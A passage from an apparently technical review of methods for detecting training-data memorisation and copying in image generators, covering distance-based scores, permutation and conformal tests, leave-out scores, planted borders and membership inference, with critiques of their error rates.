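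A perfect generator would therefore score roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on evenly spread data, not 1. Alaa and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 on patient records as meaning that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, but a generator that had copied no patient's record could score about the same.

Authenticity is also closely related to the calibrated distance. Stein and colleagues' version becomes exactly the authenticity rule if it averages over one neighbour instead of 50 and the threshold is set at 1. Much of the trouble with authenticity comes from that very loose threshold. Duplicates are a problem for authenticity too. If a training image has an exact duplicate, its nearest neighbour is at distance 0, so a slightly noisy copy of it counts as authentic.

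### Testing the scores on images no model had seen

Stein and colleagues checked whether C_T and authenticity respond to memorisation. They first used the calibrated pixel distance to search the output of their 41 generators for copies. On CIFAR-10, most of the 13 models produced exact copies, and the more capable models tended to copy more. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms.

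Both scores worked in a controlled experiment on faces. Stein and colleagues used a variational autoencoder with 62 layers, setting the first layers from a training photograph and the rest at random. Setting more layers from the photograph made the output resemble it more. Nearly 100% of the images counted as authentic when no layers were set this way, but only 20% did when 41 were. C_T was positive below 15 layers and increasingly negative above that.

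They then replaced the CIFAR-10 training set with test images, which the models had never seen and so could not have copied. A score that measures memorisation should therefore change. Both scores stayed almost the same, so they must have depended mostly on something else.

This result has two qualifications. CIFAR-10's test set contains near-duplicates of its training images, so the replacement images were not entirely new to the models. And if only a small share of a generator's images are copies, they would barely change even a good average. The experiment shows that other properties mask memorisation in ordinary generators, but it doesn't rule out that the scores could detect memorisation in other cases.

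To identify those properties, Stein and colleagues drew 1,000 training points from five clusters on a plane and scored several artificial generators. The authenticity column gives the share of authentic points, and a negative C_T should indicate copying.

| Generator | Authentic | C_T | Modified C_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| New points from the same clusters | 41.2% | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Only the centres of the clusters | 20.0% | −16.14 | −0.86 |
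| Training points, returned unchanged | 0% | −25.26 | −16.71 |
| Clusters spread 1.5 times too widely | 46.6% | 7.16 | −0.62 |
| Clusters spread 4.5 times too widely | 77.3% | 18.42 | 1.37 |

A lack of variety affects C_T in the same way as copying. A generator that returns only cluster centres copies nothing, but training points are most crowded there, so its output lies closer to training points than a typical held-out point does. Under the authenticity test, well over half of a perfect generator's points count as unauthentic, close to the share expected in two dimensions, and the score improves as the generator gets worse. Stein and colleagues conclude that C_T mainly reflects shrinking variety and authenticity mainly reflects how realistic the images are.

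The modified C_T swaps the roles of the training and generated points, measuring how far each training point and each held-out point is from the nearest generated one. Cluster centres are about equally far from training and held-out points, so the false alarm nearly disappears, while copied training points still stand out. On CIFAR-10 the modified version did better than the original but did not track the number of copies well.

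The CIFAR-10 results also show how strongly image quality can hide copying. With DINOv2 as the encoder, eight of the models had C_T scores between +49 and +69, which would indicate severe underfitting and no copying, even though the direct search had found exact copies from most of the 13 models.

Stein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to search directly for copies with the calibrated pixel distance and inspect the results. They admit that this takes a lot of labour and tuning. They averaged over 50 neighbours for three datasets but only 3 for ImageNet, where they searched within each class, and they found no settings that worked for every model and dataset. Some flagged ImageNet and bedroom pictures were no closer to their match than the match was to its own neighbours. Because someone has to adjust the threshold by hand, they recommend reporting the share of memorised images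 but not using it to rank models.

### Which errors each comparison trades for others

| Comparison | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated pixel distance | False alarms from skies and other common plain scenes | Misses copies of images repeated dozens of times |
| Ratio of the two nearest distances | The same false alarms, and their growth with the training set | Misses copies of images with even one twin, and many template copies; can flag rare subjects |
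| Data-copying test | False alarms from hubs and from collections in which everything looks alike | Misses rare copies and copies offset by poor images; flags generators with little variety |
| Authenticity | Misses caused by one threshold for crowded and sparse regions | Flags about half of a perfect generator's images; misses copies of duplicated images |

Researchers who need to find particular copies should remove duplicates and then start with the calibrated distance or the ratio rule, because the data-copying test does not assess single images. Held-out images can show how many flagged images to expect by accident, once any that duplicate training images are removed so that they don't inflate the baseline. Suppose the ratio rule flags 30 of 10,000 generated images and 4 of 10,000 held-out ones. Ordinary resemblance would then explain about 4 of the 30, leaving about 26 that it does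 not explain. The counts do not identify the accidental matches, so someone has to look at all 30 pairs. Shuffling the labels of training and held-out images can turn this comparison of counts into a test with an exact error rate.

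## Can the test be given a known error rate?

To know how often a test raises false alarms, researchers need the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores the test would give if the generator had copied nothing. The p-value is the probability that a score drawn from this distribution is at least as high as the observed one. If researchers flag a generator only when its p-value is 0.05 or lower, they will flag at most 5% of generators that copied nothing.

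A threshold such as 0.5 under SSCD comes with no null distribution. Majhi and Bagchi argue that finding the right null distribution is the hard part of testing for memorisation, because good scores already exist. They propose one for whole generators and another for single images.

### Shuffling the labels

The whole-generator test needs a batch of generated images and equal numbers of training and held-out images.

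1. Researchers compute a score for how much more the generated images resemble the training images than the held-out ones. A simple one is the nearest-neighbour fraction, the share of generated images whose closest real image is a training image.
2. They mix the real images together, hand out the labels "training" and "held-out" at random, and compute the score again for the same generated images.
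3. They repeat the shuffle, for example 199 times, and compute

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the true labels give a nearest-neighbour fraction of 70% and three of the 199 shuffles reach 70%, p is 4/200, or 0.02.

If the generator has memorised nothing, the true labels are equivalent to another random assignment. The true score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so it lands in the top ten with probability 10/200, or 5%. This false-alarm rate holds for any score and any number of images, and ties can only lower it. Hubs don't raise it either, because a hub is equally likely to receive either label.

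The argument requires the held-out images to be a random part of the same collection. Without memorisation, a generator may well produce images that resemble its training data in general, but they can't be systematically closer to the training images than to images set aside at random. If the held-out images come from another year or another hospital, the generated images can be closer to the training images even without memorisation.

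### A generator that only looks like a copier

The data-copying test of Meehan and colleagues also uses training, held-out and generated images, but it assumes that images from a generator that doesn't copy would lie as far from the training set as held-out images do. Majhi and Bagchi use points in ten dimensions to show how this assumption can fail. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from the same bell-shaped cloud, then 500 points from each of four artificial generators, three of which had no access to the training points. The average distance from a held-out point to its nearest training point was 2.14.

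| Generator | Average distance to the nearest training point | Z in the data-copying test | p-value from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the true spread, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| True spread, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 times the true spread, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| True spread, with 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

A Z far below zero is supposed to indicate copying, but the narrow generator has a more extreme Z than the one that really copies. The narrow generator's points crowd into the middle of the cloud, where they are close to every real point, including the held-out ones. Shuffling removes the effect because these points are no closer to the training points than to the held-out points. Generating more images doesn't help the data-copying test, because Majhi and Bagchi prove that Z keeps falling for such a generator as the samples grow,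 which makes a false alarm more certain.

### Overfitting without copying

Majhi and Bagchi tested 29 real generators. Sixteen were small CIFAR-10 diffusion models, including those whose copying stopped as the training set grew, and 13 were GANs and variational autoencoders trained on between 50 and 50,000 images. They took 500 images from each model and counted an image as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the usual distance between neighbouring real images. Four models clearly copied, with copies making up at least a fifth of their images. Another 24 copied essentially nothing, with at most six copies each. Majhi and Bagchi set the remaining model aside as borderline.

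The table shows how many generators each test flagged at the 5% level. For all but three models, the held-out images came from a random split. Those three had trained on all the available images.

| Test | Copiers flagged (of 4) | Non-copiers flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-copying test, with its original null distribution | 4 | 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour fraction, with shuffling | 4 | 7 |
| Z from the data-copying test, with shuffling | 4 | 5 |
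| Count of near-duplicates, with shuffling | 4 | 0 |

The count of near-duplicates is the number of generated images within the copy cutoff of a training image, minus the number within the same cutoff of a held-out image.

A test with a 5% error rate should flag about one of 24 generators by accident, so chance alone doesn't explain the seven that the nearest-neighbour fraction flagged. Shuffling tests whether the output depends on the particular training images, and for an overfitted generator it does, even if the generator copies none of them. For example, a GAN trained on only 50 images produced images that were closer to a training image than to a held-out one 83.6% of the time, but none of the 500 was a copy. The nearest-neighbour fraction counts an image that is only slightly closer to a training image in the same way as an exact copy. A count limited to near-duplicates ignores such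 images, because only copying puts generated images that close to training images.

The comparison somewhat favours the count because Majhi and Bagchi decided which generators were copiers using pixel distance and a cutoff of a quarter of the usual spacing, and the count uses the same cutoff. Both their labels and the count could miss a copy shifted by two pixels. When they varied the count's cutoff between 0.15 and 0.5 of the usual spacing, the decision changed for three of the six closest cases. The strictest cutoff missed one of the four copiers, and the loosest flagged two non-copiers.

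They therefore recommend a related score that depends less on any one cutoff. It puts a ball around each generated and each real image and counts the separate places where the balls of generated and training images overlap. It then subtracts the same count for held-out images and adds up the differences for every radius up to the cutoff. This score flagged all four copiers and one of the 24 non-copiers, which is about as many false positives as expected at a 5% error rate. The overlaps can also be used to estimate how many different images a generator has copied. For one model trained on 200 images, which made 401 copies of 128 different images, the estimate was 116.

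Limiting the score to near-duplicates also helps detect rare copying. Majhi and Bagchi took 500 images from a model that copied nothing and replaced some of them with slightly noisy copies of training images. With ten copies, or 2% of the batch, the count and the recommended score flagged the generator in all five repeats. The nearest-neighbour fraction needed 50 copies. But the injected copies were probably cleaner than those a generator makes itself. The borderline model made 24 copies, and its p-value under the recommended score was 0.055 with CIFAR-10 test images held out and 0.02 with a random split.

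### Testing one image at a time

Shuffling can show that a generator copies, but not whether it has memorised a particular photograph. To test for that, Majhi and Bagchi needed images that Stable Diffusion was known to reproduce. *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) already contained 3,000 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1 reproduce 151 such images.

Hong and colleagues found many of the prompts without the training data. Their program started from a row of blank words and repeatedly replaced one word with a suggestion from a language model. It favoured words that increased the prompt's effect on the generator's first noise prediction, since earlier researchers had linked a strong effect to memorisation. Hong and colleagues then generated 100 images from each of the most promising prompts and used SSCD to find groups of at least 20 that looked alike. They searched the web for the originals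 and had people check the matches.

Only 61 of the originals were still online for Majhi and Bagchi's audit, along with 1,826 prompts for them. For each original, they computed the SSCD similarity of every image generated from its prompts, typically about 21, and took the median. They did the same for 300 control images, generating 12 images from each one's caption. The controls were also training images with many duplicates, but the generator had not memorised them. The p-value of an image is then

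p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

If seven of the 300 controls score at least as high as the generated image, p is 8/301, or 0.027. This is a conformal p-value, which Bates, Candès and colleagues studied as a general way to detect outliers in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). It is valid if a non-memorised image would score like one more control.

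Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use the same method for language models in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. When they gave a model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, it reproduced the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly for 7.54% of them. Allowing for chance in the controls, they put the rate for comparable passages written after training at 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was ordinary predictability. They also note that a control that turns out to be in the training data only makes the test stricter.

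#### From one image to a list

Most flagged images may not be copies, even if each has a low p-value. Suppose researchers test 10,000 images, of which 50 are memorised, and flag those with p-values of 0.01 or lower. They will wrongly flag about 100 images, so even if they catch all 50 memorised images, about two-thirds of the flags will be wrong. The false-discovery rate is the expected share of wrong flags among all flags.

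*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as a standard way to control the false discovery rate. To apply it to 61 images at a rate of 5%, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 61, and select the k images with the smallest p-values.

Majhi and Bagchi's audit selected, or certified, 36 of the 61 images. To be selected, an image needed a median SSCD similarity above 0.179, far below the usual thresholds. Controls averaged about 0.06, so a median of 0.2 was unusual.

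The number of controls limits what the audit can find, because no p-value can be lower than 1 / (1 + number of controls). With 61 controls the minimum is 0.016, and the procedure selects nothing unless at least 20 images have that p-value. Searches for rare copies need more controls. For the procedure to select 36 memorised images from 10,000 candidates at the same 5% rate, researchers would need more than 5,500 controls, even if all 36 scored above every control.

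All the p-values depend on the same controls, so an unusual set of controls distorts them together. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, but only on average over all the sets of controls that researchers might have drawn. A company that reuses one unlucky set could have too many false alarms in every audit. Bates and colleagues also developed stricter p-values that protect against this, but using them means missing more memorised images.

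Majhi and Bagchi checked the false-alarm rate directly by treating 61 controls as candidates and using the other 239 for comparison. In 20,000 random splits, the audit certified any of these controls only 0.01% of the time.

### How controls go wrong

Controls seem easy to construct, but Majhi and Bagchi tried two natural approaches that gave badly wrong answers.

The valid comparison is between a candidate image's similarity to the pictures generated from its caption and the same measure for control images, which the generator has not memorised. Another approach uses random images, and treats an image as memorised if the pictures generated from its caption resemble it more than they resemble almost any random image. This flags images that were not memorised, because a caption describes its own image. The caption of a photograph of a red barn in snow produces a red barn in snow, which resembles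 that photograph more than it resembles a random picture of a handbag. Under this design, the test flagged 596 of 2,365 control images, about a quarter.

The other approach saves computing time by generating one picture from each of many control captions, pooling the similarities, and drawing 21 at random for each median. These medians had a standard deviation of 0.016. When Majhi and Bagchi instead generated several pictures from each control caption and took the median for that caption, the standard deviation was 0.050. Some captions describe their images more closely than others, so all of their pictures score higher. Pooling averages this difference away and makes ordinary scores look exceptional. With the pooled controls, the audit certified 47 images instead of 36. Generating more pictures per caption doesn't make up for having too few captions.

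A face-recognition study by Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), *Contamination at the Operating Point*, suggests another kind of mismatch. They checked whether the people in a benchmark also appeared in a training set of about two million people. To set the threshold, they searched for 4,000 people from the training set with each person's own entry hidden, and chose the value that only 0.1% of them exceeded.

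The search flagged 510 people, or 14.3% of the benchmark, and human reviewers who looked at 100 of them confirmed 69.2%. If that share holds for all 510, about 157 flags were wrong. That is roughly 5% of the people who were not in the training set, about fifty times the intended rate. The reviewers may have missed some real matches. Dai and colleagues also took the highest score over several photographs of each benchmark person but used only one image for each control, and the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. The same mismatch would affect a test on generated images if the candidates had more pictures than the controls.

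For many detectors, the false-alarm rate is measured but not guaranteed. *Broken Memories* (2026) reports the share of memorised prompts detected when 1% of 500 ordinary prompts raise a false alarm. That is five prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The rate could also differ for ordinary training captions, because the ordinary prompts came from a gallery of generated art, another dataset's captions and a language model, while the memorised ones came from the training captions.

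### Typical and occasional copying

*MemBench* counts a generated image as memorised if its SSCD similarity to the original is above 0.5. Majhi and Bagchi applied this threshold to sets of generated images, flagging an original if any image generated from its prompts exceeded it. This fixed rule flagged 39 of the 61 originals, and the audit flagged 36. The two methods disagreed about 15 originals. The rule alone flagged nine of these, and the audit alone flagged six.

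The nine images that only the rule flagged typically had a median similarity of 0.12, and about 7% of their pictures passed 0.5. The generator copied them occasionally, but too rarely to raise the median much. The audit's six extra images probably had pictures that were consistently closer to the original than normal but never above 0.5.

A calibrated maximum can detect both patterns. Majhi and Bagchi compared the highest similarity among 12 pictures for each original with the highest among 12 pictures for each control. This test certified about 46 of the 61 images, including all six from the audit, about seven of the nine found by the fixed rule, and about three that both had missed. The fixed rule's weakness was therefore its threshold, which had no known error rate and was too high for some of the images, rather than its use of the highest score.

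The audit needed little computing time on this benchmark. With two generated pictures per original, it certified about 37 images, and generating more pictures did not raise that number. Two were enough because Stable Diffusion often copies these images. If the generator copied an image only once in a hundred tries, two pictures would almost never include a copy.

### What happens to methods that prevent copying

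Researchers use *MemBench* to score methods that stop a trained generator from copying, including recent ones such as the method in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026). Majhi and Bagchi retested the benchmark's original methods. For each method, they regenerated the controls as well as the candidates, because a method that changes every picture also changes which scores are ordinary.

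| Method | Images certified by the audit | Images flagged by the 0.5 rule | Generated pictures above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 |
| Add four random tokens to the prompt | 11 | 22 | 171 |
| Add four random numbers to the prompt | 10 | 22 | 181 |
| Rescale the generator's attention to the prompt | 6 | 17 | 114 |
| Adjust the prompt's embedding, benchmark strength | 0 | 21 | 73 |
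| Adjust the prompt's embedding, stronger | 0 | 9 | 21 |

Most of the methods seem to solve about half the problem under the fixed rule, but they solve between two-thirds and all of it under the audit. Losing a certification doesn't prove that copying fell, so Majhi and Bagchi also compared the scores directly. All 36 certified images had a lower median similarity under every method, typically by 0.26 to 0.43, while the controls changed by less than 0.01.

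But copies can remain even when no images are certified. With the prompt embedding adjusted at the benchmark's strength, 73 pictures still exceeded 0.5, and they came from 21 originals. In a copyright or privacy dispute, those occasional copies may matter more than the typical picture. The calibrated maximum would be a better test for them, but the mitigation results use only the median.

The gap between the methods also depends on what researchers count. The rule flags an original if a single picture passes, so an original whose copies fall from 20 to one is still flagged. Hong and colleagues reported the share of generated pictures above 0.5, which fell from 45.1% to 9.4% with four random tokens. This drop of almost four-fifths is larger than the audit found.

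Hong and colleagues had also looked for an informal version of a null distribution. They ran the same prompts through a web image search, and the results had a similarity of 0.088 to the memorised images. They used this as a target for pictures that fit the prompt without copying. With four random tokens, the average similarity was still 0.282. They warned that lowering similarity can make pictures fit their prompts less well, as happened with every method.

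### When the copy is of a template

Stable Diffusion 2 mostly repeats templates, such as the shop's furnished room with different carpets. Majhi and Bagchi tested it with 219 prompts that Webster had extracted. They found images for 197 of the prompts by matching captions, and generated eight pictures from each.

The audit certified none of the pictures. The median similarity between the pictures and their matched originals was 0.030, lower than the 0.058 for the controls. Of the 1,576 pictures, 1,184 scored above 0.5 against some image on the list, but only 40 of these matched the image paired with their own caption. Two photographs of the same room with different carpets would normally be similar, so a median of 0.030 suggests that the captions often produced an entirely different picture, such as a close-up of the carpet.

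Majhi and Bagchi then compared each prompt's pictures with all the candidate images and kept the highest similarity for each picture. This time the audit selected 189 of the 197 prompts. Their median score was 0.72, and the highest control score was 0.16. When the researchers grouped the candidate images into 56 families of similar pictures, the audit selected 27 families.

These figures are good evidence of copying, but their 5% false-discovery rate isn't reliable. The controls used general captions, while most of the candidate images showed flooring. A caption about flooring could produce a high score without any memorisation, because one picture of a carpeted room resembles another. Better controls would use captions of flooring photographs that the generator had not memorised.

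### What the guarantees depend on

Both of Majhi and Bagchi's tests need training images, which outsiders often lack. The single-image audit also tests only the images on its list, so finding no memorisation in a list of 61 images is little evidence about the billions that are not on it.

An exact error rate for a whole generator requires a random split between training and held-out images, which does not exist for Stable Diffusion. Majhi and Bagchi used memorised images in place of the training set and other training images in place of the held-out set. The test flagged the generator in all five random draws of the held-out images. They then repeated the test with pictures generated from ordinary captions, which it should not flag. The near-duplicate and nearest-neighbour scores did not flag them, but Z from the data-copying test did in every draw. The two sets of real images were therefore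 not fully interchangeable, and the test's p-values for Stable Diffusion are approximate. A developer could avoid this problem by setting aside a random sample of images before training.

The near-duplicate scores also use pixels, although most of the copying in Stable Diffusion is looser. Only 39 of the 1,826 pictures generated from the memorised prompts were pixel-level copies, and they came from five originals. A whole-generator test for pixel-level copies alone could pass a generator that often repeats layouts.

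The evidence for the single-image audit comes mainly from one benchmark and one family of models. The audit certified 35 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including 32 it had also certified for version 1.4, and 30 for RealisticVision, including 29 it had also certified for 1.4. But version 1.5 continued the training of 1.4, and RealisticVision is a modified version of 1.5, so all three may have inherited the same copies. Nobody yet knows how many controls or pictures the audit would need for an unrelated generator.

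Some images have no good controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle will never write a new one for comparison. Famous paintings pose the same difficulty for image generators. Researchers can still compare such a work with looser controls, but should report how loose the match is.

### Raising the alarm before the image is finished

A detector could in principle stop a copy while a diffusion model is still removing noise, but repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If each of 18 independent checks had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 60% of original images would set off at least one. Chen and colleagues also check repeatedly when they steer images away from their nearest training image, but they do not control the overall false-alarm rate.

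*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* compares two solutions on a CIFAR-10 model that generates images in 18 steps. At each step, a small network scores the unfinished image using signals from inside the generator, such as how uneven its internal activity is. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the steps, so each gets about 0.28%. The other solution finds the highest score each image in a set of original images reaches over the 18 steps, then sets a single threshold that only 5% of those highest scores exceed.

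Both solutions keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average, but the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because an image with a high score at one step usually has a high score at the next. In the experiments, the correction falsely flagged about 2% of original images, compared with 4% to 5% for the maximum. Both caught more than 99% of the copies. The maximum needs only 19 original images to set a threshold, while the correction needs 359. With the unevenness signal, the maximum also raised the alarm roughly one step earlier than the correction.

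The detection rate is so high partly because the experiment left out the difficult images. Of the 25,000 generated images, 17,015 had an SSCD similarity between 0.5 and 0.9, too high to count as original and too low to count as a copy. The guarantee doesn't cover these images. If SSCD gave a copy a score below 0.5, an alarm on that image would count as an error.

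## What can other kinds of test see that a distance cannot?

Every test so far starts from images that the generator has already produced. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, point out that a similarity score measures one generated dataset, not the model that produced it. If the model can reproduce a training image but did not do so in that dataset, the score is unaffected.

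A distance also can't show why a generated image resembles a training image. A generated sunset may lie close to a training photograph because the model stored that photograph or because it learned what sunsets look like from thousands of others. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the photograph.

### Training again without the image

In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams turn this idea into a score for each training image x:

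score(x) = log P(x | trained with x) − log P(x | trained without x)

P is the probability density that the model assigns to the image, averaged over several training runs because training is partly random. A score of 0 means that leaving the image out of training does not change this density. A score of 10 means that the density is e^10, or about 22,000, times as high when the model trains on the image.

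The researchers used variational autoencoders, which, unlike GANs, allow an estimate of how probable an image is. One handwritten digit had a log-probability of about −178 under models that had not trained on it and −97, about average for that digit, under models that had. Its score was therefore about 80. This means training on the image made it about e^80 times more probable, or about 8% more probable per pixel on average across its 1,024 pixels. The image had this score even though the model had no gap between its losses on training and test images, which researchers sometimes take as evidence that a model has not memorised anything.

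Van den Burg and Williams compared the score with their own ratio of a training image's distances to held-out and generated images. They found no strong correlation on photographs of faces and no clear relation on digits. A photograph can have a high score with no generated image near it, because the sample happened not to include one. It can also have a low score with many generated images nearby, if it lies in a crowded region where the model would have produced them without training on it.

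This comparison may slightly understate how useful distances are. The researchers measured distance between the pixels of shrunken images, and they tested variational autoencoders, which tend to make blurry pictures that rarely match a photograph closely. The relation might have been stronger with a copy-detection encoder and a diffusion model.

The leave-out score could help with the disputed matches. A model trained without one particular picture of the French flag will still draw the flag. But if removing the only copy of a press photograph from the training set stops the model from producing it, the earlier match was memorisation.

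However, the score can barely detect memorisation of duplicated images. If a training set contains an image twice, removing one copy leaves the other, so the probability the model assigns to the image hardly changes. The researchers say they deliberately set duplicates aside, but duplicated images are the ones that generators copy most often. Testing such an image would require removing all its copies together.

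Computing time is the other obstacle. Leaving out each CIFAR-10 image in turn would take at least 50,000 training runs. Van den Burg and Williams instead split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, each without a different part. They did this for ten different splits, so each image was left out of the training data for 10 of the 100 models. Their main experiments took about 200 hours on one desktop graphics card, with small models and 32-pixel images. Kriplani and colleagues needed four days and ten hours on four high-end cards to train Stable Diffusion 2.1's main network on 200,000 images, so a hundred such runs would take more than a year.

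Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, apply the leave-out definition to diffusion models and look for a measure that takes less computation. They measure how sharply the model's training loss curves around an image, which requires no generated images. In models trained on small sets of faces, the average curvature at training images began to differ from the average at held-out images at about the point where copying began to accelerate. Developers could use this to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't identify the copied images, because once a model was copying heavily, the curvature at an individual image did not predict how often the model reproduced it. The researchers also identified the start of copying with the ratio of the two nearest distances, which can miss copies of images that are duplicated in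 the training set, so their evidence has the same limitation.

### Planting a random grey border

Kriplani and colleagues avoid retraining for each image by adding a detail that a model could only know by having stored it. Their method, SolidMark, works as follows:

1. They give each training image a random number between 0 and 1, called its key, and put a border around the image in the matching shade of grey.
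2. They train the generator on the bordered images and their captions.
3. To test an image, they blank out its border and have the generator fill it in from the rest of the picture and the caption.
4. They average the pixels of the new border. If the result is within a set tolerance of the key, they count the image as memorised.

If part of the picture itself is hidden, such as half a sky, a generator can often fill it in without having seen the photograph, but it can't work out the border's random shade of grey from the rest of the picture. The method also tests a chosen image directly, without waiting for the generator to produce a copy.

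If the keys are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a blind guess falls within a tolerance δ of the key with a probability of about 2δ, or slightly less for guesses near the ends of the range. The table compares the researchers' counts with this baseline, assuming that they tested each of the 5,000 images in the Stable Diffusion set once.

| Border filled in for 5,000 images | Within 0.1 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.005 |
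|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 950–1,000 | 490–500 | about 50 |
| Model trained on faces, without captions | 924 | 466 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on the 5,000 images | 1,085 | 557 | 68 |
| The same model, test images slightly blurred | 1,049 | 516 | 42 |
| The same model, test images rotated by 2 degrees | 1,047 | 528 | 45 |

The face model did no better than guessing, so its counts are not evidence of memorisation, although the paper presents them as such. The fine-tuned model did somewhat better. At the strictest tolerance, a slight blur or rotation reduced its count to the level of guessing. This fits the researchers' conclusion that SolidMark detects memory of exact pixels and not of a picture's general content, but without the blur or rotation the count was only about 18 images above guessing.

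Kriplani and colleagues retested four ways of reducing copying by altering the prompt, such as adding random words or numbers. In the original study, these methods had cut the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity by 3.6% to 16.3%. Under SolidMark, which tests pixel-level memory, the change in the number of memorised images ranged from −6.6% to +5.5%. The researchers conclude that looser copying depends more on cues in the prompt than pixel-level memory does.

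That may be right, but the test could hardly have shown otherwise. The reported percentages imply that the model started with about 55 matches at the strictest tolerance, where blind guessing would produce 50. At the other tolerances, too, guessing would account for about nine-tenths of the matches. A method that erased every memory would therefore have lowered the counts by only about 10%, which is not much more than their random variation. Subtracting the expected number of lucky guesses before comparing methods would make this clear.

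The researchers stress that the test is weak for heavily duplicated images. If a photograph appears many times in the training set, each appearance gets its own random border, so the model has no single border to learn. To check how much this matters, they repeated 50 images between two and five times, tested each image ten times, and counted it as memorised if a border matched any of its keys. At the strictest tolerance, the share rose from 10% with two appearances to 36% with five. But having more keys also makes a match by luck more likely. If all the guesses were independent, chance alone would produce about 18% with two keys and 39% with five.

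They also trained a model on data in which all the repeats of an image had the same border. Ten of the images appeared 2,000 times each, and the model came within 0.1 of the key for only four of them and within 0.005 for none. A model trained on a picture tens of thousands of times has very probably stored it, so SolidMark seems to miss the most heavily repeated images even when all the copies have the same border. Kriplani and colleagues recommend adding a pixel-distance search when the training set contains many exact duplicates.

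SolidMark also can't test an existing model unless someone fine-tunes it on bordered images, and then the test covers only what the model memorised during fine-tuning.

### Was this image in the training set?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular image. It can succeed even if the model never reproduces the image, because models usually make smaller errors on their training data.

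*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which recovered 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, also tested whether a model had trained on a given image. It used 16 models, each trained on a random half of the collection, so that every image was in the training set of some models and not of others. The test added noise to each image and measured how well each model predicted that noise. This gave one range of errors for models that had trained on the image and another for models that had not. The test then checked which range better fitted the error of the model under test.

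The method identified 71% of a model's training images at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of images the model had not seen. Averaging the errors over several draws of noise and over mirrored versions of the image helped most at stricter settings. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unseen images, averaging raised the share of training images identified from 7% to 44%.

By comparison, only 2.5% of the collection was extracted. Most training images therefore left a detectable trace in a model that did not visibly copy them, and the trace doesn't mean that they were copied. A patient may care that anyone can tell their scan was in a hospital's dataset, but a photographer with a copyright claim usually needs to show that the output resembles the photograph.

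Duplicates also make membership inference harder, because a model that had not trained on one copy might have trained on the other. The images whose membership was hardest to infer were all duplicates.

Membership is much harder to infer for a large model trained on web images. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, add noise to an image and record the model's prediction of the noise, first with the image's own caption and then with other captions. They check whether moving the first prediction slightly towards the others would reduce its error. This usually helps less for training images than for other images. The method needs the model's noise predictions but not its weights.

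They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training image scores higher than a randomly chosen image from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95 on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 given extra training on small collections. It was only 0.60 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its original training data, though this was the highest of the eight methods they compared. When the method wrongly flagged 5% of the outside images, it identified 10.1% of the training images. If half of a photographer's 1,000 pictures had been in the training set, it would flag about 50 of those and 25 of the rest, so a third of its flags would be wrong.

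*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only the images a model generates, so outsiders can use it on a closed service. The method rewords the caption and checks how closely the generated images still match the target. In tests by Cha and colleagues, it had an AUC of 0.57 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Distance to the generated images can also serve as a crude membership test. According to *PRIVET* (2025), raw distance ranks images mainly by how crowded their region is, and only secondarily by whether the model trained on them.

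### Data that pass the distance test and still leak

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the results of a distance test and a membership test can differ. DCR stands for distance to the closest record, and companies that sell synthetic data commonly use it as evidence that their products protect privacy. In the usual version, a generated dataset passes if the 5th percentile of its distances to the training data is at least as large as the same figure for held-out data. The paper's evidence comes entirely from tables of personal records, such as census answers and bank transactions, not from images.

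The researchers paired each of three older kinds of generator with each of three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every generated dataset passed the distance test and two related ones. They then attacked individual records by training 1,000 models for each, half with the record and half without, and training a classifier to tell the two groups' generated datasets apart.

In one combination they attacked all 1,000 training records. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every generated dataset had passed. The average distance to the training data had no visible relation to how exposed a record was. In one example, using a stricter or looser percentile than the 5th made no difference.

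Diffusion models built for tables also leaked information about their training data, even though all 20 of the datasets they generated passed the distance test. For one of the two kinds of model, an attack with access to the model's internals identified more than 20% of the training records in every case, with no false alarms. Each test included only 200 records from outside the training set, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

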